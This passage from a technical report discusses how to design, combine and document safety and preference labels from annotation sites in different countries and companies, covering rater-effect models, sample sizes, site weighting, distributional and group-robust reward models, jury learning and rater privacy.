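where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that a model of this kind, Crowd-BT, is a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models with opposite scores.

Suppose Site 1 supplies 60% of the labels and 73% of its raters prefer A to B, while Site 2 supplies 40% and only 27% of its raters prefer A. The sites disagree in the same way on every other pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scores A about 0.2 higher than B. If the reliability model sets $q$ to 1 for Site 1 and 0 for Site 2, the gap grows to 1, because Site 2's votes for B count as evidence for A. The model would fit the data equally well with all the scores reversed and the values of $q$ swapped. Deciding which site is "wrong" therefore requires an added assumption, such as that most raters are reliable.

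Chew and colleagues propose a way to check whether it is reasonable to assume that each item has a single correct label. Raters explain their labels, and other raters judge whether each label and explanation make sense. If all the raters have trouble with the same items, it is plausible that those items have a correct label that is hard to determine. If certain raters consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, they probably hold different standards. The researchers developed the method on data from only four raters, but a developer could use it to see whether raters accept explanations from their own site more often than explanations from other sites.

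### Misfit as a reason to investigate

Rasch practice partly answers the objection. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch analysts treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept they are trying to measure, rather than adding terms until the model fits. In the hate-speech dataset, for example, the question about genocide originally had five possible answers, but people did not use them as an ordered scale, so the dataset's creators reduced them to two.

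Agreement alone would not reveal such a problem. The nine language models agreed well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.76, even though that question's thresholds were in the wrong order.

Misfit can also indicate a difference in values. For example, a rater of average severity might score most responses about as the model predicts, but give a 2 to every response that helps adults say no to their parents, where the model predicts an average of 3.87. An automatic correction would leave these scores as unexplained error or give her less weight. An analyst who looked at them would notice that they concern one subject and could ask her why she scored those responses low.

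Model fit does not always reveal that sites define harm differently. If raters at one site have a stricter idea of harm on all subjects, the site's severity term absorbs the whole difference and leaves no misfit. The analyst then sees no reason to investigate, and the correction removes the site's stricter standard from the labels.

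## Designing and combining labels from several sites

To separate a country's effect from a company's, a developer has to set up the right comparison before labeling starts. It then has to decide what to do about any difference it finds.

### Two companies in two countries

Suppose a developer hires two annotation companies that each have raters in the Philippines and the United States. That gives four sites, each with 100 raters who label responses as safe or unsafe. All raters get the same instructions, examples and software, and each of them rates three kinds of items:

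- **20 randomly assigned items.** The developer draws 8,000 responses from its users' conversations and sends 2,000 to each site at random, so that a large gap between sites reflects the raters.
- **10 anchor items**, from a set of 200 that all four sites rate. These show which subjects divide the sites, so the set needs material from both countries.
- **5 repeated items**, which the rater already judged at least a week earlier. These show how often raters disagree with themselves.

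Here are invented results for the random items:

| Share labeled unsafe | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 50% | 44% |
| United States | 40% | 34% |

The region effect, measured by comparing countries within the same company, is 10 percentage points at both companies. The institution effect, measured by comparing companies within the same country, is 6 points in both countries. A developer that had hired only Company 1 in the Philippines and Company 2 in the United States would have seen a 16-point gap and could not have determined how much of it came from region and how much from institution.

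The gap between countries may exist only at Company 1, for example if Company 2's raters label 34% of items unsafe in both countries. A difference in national values should appear at both companies, so the developer should first check how Company 1 recruits and manages its raters in each country.

Because the instructions are identical, the institution effect here reflects only differences in recruitment, training, pay and supervision. To measure the effect of instructions as well, the developer can give different instructions to a random half of the raters at each site. The comparison fails if a company passes its Philippine work to a subcontractor, and it is hard to interpret if reviewers change labels before delivery. The contract should therefore forbid subcontracting and require the companies to deliver the original labels.

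### How many labels and raters it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each site needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent labels. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For shares of 50% and 40%, this gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 385. For 50% and 45%, it gives about 1,560.

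Labels from one rater are not independent, because a harsh rater is harsh every time. If the correlation between two labels from the same rater is 0.2 (an invented value), the design effect gives these requirements for the 10-point difference:

| Labels per rater | Raters per site | Labels per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 20 | 93 | 1,860 |
| 100 | 81 | 8,100 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 78,000 |

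The site needs at least 0.2 × 385 = 77 raters, however many labels each rater gives. The example's 100 raters with 20 random items each are enough to compare two sites. Checking whether the gap between countries differs by 10 points from one company to the other would take about twice as many raters.

The same formula applies to a single response. If 50% of raters at one site and 40% at another would call it unsafe, the developer would need 385 raters per site to detect the difference. In the example, only five raters per site judge each anchor item, so the developer should compare groups of anchor items, such as all those about drugs.

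Raters on a team also share a lead, so adding raters doesn't average out differences between teams. Suppose scores for teams in the same company and country have a standard deviation of 5 points. With one team per site, the estimated region effect has a standard error of 5 points even with unlimited raters, so a gap of 10 points could just barely be due to chance. Four teams per site would halve that error.

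The repeated items show how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If yes-or-no safety labels were equally inconsistent, with errors equally likely in both directions, a 10-point gap in raters' settled views would appear as a gap of about 7 points, and detecting it would take twice as many labels. Repeated items are less useful for deciding which raters to remove, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found no separate cluster of bad raters.

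For preference labels, the share of raters choosing "response A" does not show what kind of response they prefer if the order of the responses is random. The developer can instead count how often raters choose the response with a given feature, such as the more cautious one, and use the same sample sizes.

### Removing a difference or weighting the sites

If raters at one site misread an instruction, the developer can have them relabel the items with clearer instructions, use a rater-effect model to subtract the site's extra severity, or move future work to one central team.

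If the difference reflects real opinions, the developer can weight each site by its country's share of the people the model will serve. Suppose 700 of 1,000 labels for some type of response come from the United States, where 40% of raters call it unsafe, and 300 come from the Philippines, where 60% do. The pooled share is 46%, so the majority verdict is "safe". But if 80% of users are Filipino, the weighted share is

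$$0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.56$$

and the verdict becomes "unsafe". The price is precision, since the 1,000 labels are now worth about 457 equally weighted ones. Collecting the labels in the right proportions would avoid this loss.

Weighting corrects only the balance between countries. If the Filipino raters are mostly young graduates, they will stand in for 80% of users, including the old and the less educated. Weighting also increases the influence of anything else specific to the site, such as how it trains raters. It can't make up for a country that no site covers, and language models that imitate the missing raters have so far been an unreliable substitute.

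The developer also has to choose the population, which could be current users, expected users, or everyone affected by what users do with the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes research on when the best single policy is the one that maximizes average reward across types of people. Finding that policy may require knowing each rater's identity or type, which datasets often omit.

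### Reward models that predict a range of scores

Weighting still produces one verdict, so the developer may prefer a method that preserves the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model estimates both an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response. The probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

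where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A response that delights one site and offends another should get a large $\sigma$. The developer can then train the language model on a pessimistic score, such as the one that only 1% of the estimated range falls below. If A has an average of 2 and a spread of 2, its pessimistic score is about −2.7. If B has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.2, its pessimistic score is about 0.5, so B wins.

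Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels. These are the results for a version that divides the range of scores into categories:

| Reward model | Prompts where it preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

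The improvement came from using the pessimistic score, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. Estimating a range did not help by itself.

Comparisons alone cannot fully determine the averages and spreads, because doubling every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two coarse labels per response solve this problem, for example whether the response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. (The paper calls these labels anchors, but they are unrelated to anchor items.) If "acceptable" is at 0 on the scale and "good" is at 1, a response that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call good has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is still 1 but the spread is only about 0.5.

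Fang and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferred answers. Accuracy was 79.4% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 78.7% for a model with averages and spreads, and 83.8% for one of their models with the extra labels. On a second benchmark, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 61.4%, and the same method lost about a point there when trained on MultiPref. The extra labels came from DeepSeek, a language model, so some of the improvement may reflect DeepSeek's knowledge. Labels from one language model also can't show how much human raters disagree, so preserving site differences would require collecting the extra labels from the raters themselves.

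A single average and spread also cannot show that raters split into two opposing groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that estimates a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. The model produced distributions with several peaks more often for items on which human raters disagreed strongly.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models instead of one. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer A too. The method needs no information about who the raters are. A developer can train a language model on each reward model, then show users several answers or let them choose a model. The ensembles matched raters' divisions better than the best possible single reward model, but a single model is easy to beat on this measure.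 It counts as one vote for A or B, so it is at least 30 points off on a 70–30 split. Training and running several language models is also expensive.

None of these methods records which site held which view. The pessimistic score also favors caution when sites disagree. In the example of the woman whose parents expect her to move home, the script and the compromise might both score lower than a vague answer that nobody strongly dislikes.

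### Protecting the worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use the raters' group directly. Training on all labels together minimizes the average error, so a small group has little influence. Their method minimizes the error for whichever group the model currently predicts worst. It repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each group's weight by an amount that grows with the model's error on that group, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
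2. Adjust the language model using these weights.

For example, suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have errors of 0.4 and 0.9. With a step size of 1, the first step multiplies the weights by $e^{0.4}$ and $e^{0.9}$. Rescaling then gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They included the country in the prompt and trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to prefer each country's most popular answer over another answer. Compared with standard training, the method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. Survey answers are not ratings of model responses, so this result supports using the method on preference labels only by analogy. In simulations, simply giving small groups more weight helped when groups differed in size, but had no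 effect when they were the same size and one was harder to learn.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that training for the average and training for the worst-served group can select different models. Suppose 90% of people gain 1 point each from a change and the other 10% lose 1 point each. The average rises by 0.8 points, so training for the average favors the change. If the 10% are the worst-served group, training for that group rejects the change, and would do so even if the other 90% gained 100 points each.

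*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) provides some evidence on the size of this trade-off. It ranks released models using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Giving more weight to the worst-served groups raised their win rate on new votes and modestly lowered that of the best-served groups. The groups were categories of prompts, often in different languages, so their preferred models could have differed because of different questions as well as different tastes.

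Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can lower average performance and offers little benefit when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn. Careless labeling can also distort how the method weights sites. If raters at one site split 90–10 on every pair and raters at another split 60–40, even a model that predicts both splits perfectly has an error of 0.33 on the first site and 0.67 on the second. The method will keep adding weight to the second site, whether its raters are deeply divided or just clicking at random. The developer should therefore check the repeated items before using the method.

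### Selecting a jury of raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgment a classifier should follow. Its model learns to predict how each rater would label a new item, using the text and the rater's identity and demographic groups. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their members' ratings, and takes the median of the juries' average ratings. A developer with several sites could reserve jury seats for raters from each site.

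The team trained the model on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from modeling individual raters.

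Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. Across the 16 juries they analyzed, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. Part of this difference may come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of raters would separate the two effects.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) later compared jury learning with other methods on five datasets and found that no method was best on all of them. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity data, the same collection Gordon and colleagues had used. Only 40% of raters overlapped between the training and test data there, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets, which may have hurt a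 method that relies on information about individual raters. On chatbot safety labels, where demographics predicted little, the team's own group-based model did worse than a language model fine-tuned on the text and raters' descriptions.

Jury learning requires many labels with rater identities and demographics attached. It also makes it easy to choose a jury that will give the desired answer, so Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition.

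### One shared standard or several

Some labels are supposed to apply a rule rather than record an opinion. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, note that a developer may want raters to set aside their own experience when a dataset is meant to capture a platform's policies. A shared standard is also harder to evade, because if a model gives more dangerous answers to users in one country, anyone can get them by claiming to be there. Halpern and colleagues generally want to preserve disagreement, but they accept that people may agree enough on safety for a single standard.

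Averaging labels does not create such a standard. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* that safety labels from diverse raters contradicted one another and that existing ways of combining them did not remove the contradictions. Someone has to write the rule, and that person's own background can influence it. DICES-990 showed that a rule based on American judgments can miss much of what most Indian raters consider unsafe.

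Preserving regional differences avoids imposing one country's view on another, but it can impose a country's majority view on everyone who lives there. If most raters in the woman's country believe that children owe their parents care, a model that follows their preferences will steer her toward the compromise, even though she asked for help saying no. A local majority may also tolerate abuse of a minority. The user's request is often a better guide than their location.

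A single standard across sites is easiest to justify when an answer could seriously harm other people, as with instructions for making a weapon. When an answer mainly affects the user, as with much family advice, there is less reason to make the model favor one region's answer and more reason to keep the disagreement in the data.

### What to record, and what to keep private

Future users of a dataset can revisit these choices only if its developer documents how it collected the labels. CrowdWorkSheets is a set of questions for this purpose, organized by the stages of a labeling project. Most of the answers describe the dataset as a whole, but finding a site effect also requires information attached to each label:

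| Stage | What CrowdWorkSheets asks | What to attach to each label |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task | Exact instructions, and which parts are subjective | Version and language of the instructions |
| Selecting raters | Whose views the developer sought or screened out | Coded rater number and country |
| Choosing a platform | Platform, pay and channels for feedback | Company, team and method of payment |
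| Analyzing labels | Patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers became final labels | Original label and any reviewer's change |
| Releasing the data | Whether labels may become outdated, and whether raters can withdraw theirs | Date and the item's place in the rater's sequence |

The questions about screening matter because screening can hide disagreement between sites. In the paper's invented case study, a developer excludes anyone who does not call certain tweets toxic, because the research team considers those tweets unambiguous. If raters at one site read the tweets differently, the screen would remove them and the final labels would show no disagreement. Readers could learn this only from the documentation.

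More detail about raters makes them easier to identify. Suppose a site has 40 raters and the dataset lists their gender (two options), age group (five), education (three) and religion (four). That makes 120 combinations. If raters were spread evenly across them, about 72% would have a combination that nobody else at the site shared. A colleague or manager who recognized a rater from these details could read that person's judgments about religion, sex or politics. Gordon and colleagues warn that outsiders could also identify raters by linking the dataset to other records.

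Denton and colleagues recommend publishing individual labels with summary statistics about raters' backgrounds. Publishing summaries instead of each rater's details reduces the risk that someone will identify a rater, but it prevents outsiders from using jury learning or testing whether age explains a gap between sites. A developer could publish the site and a coded rater number with each label, and let approved researchers study the detailed demographics under an agreement not to identify anyone. At a small site, a rater's labels together may still reveal who that person is, and the developer should explain this before raters agree to take part.
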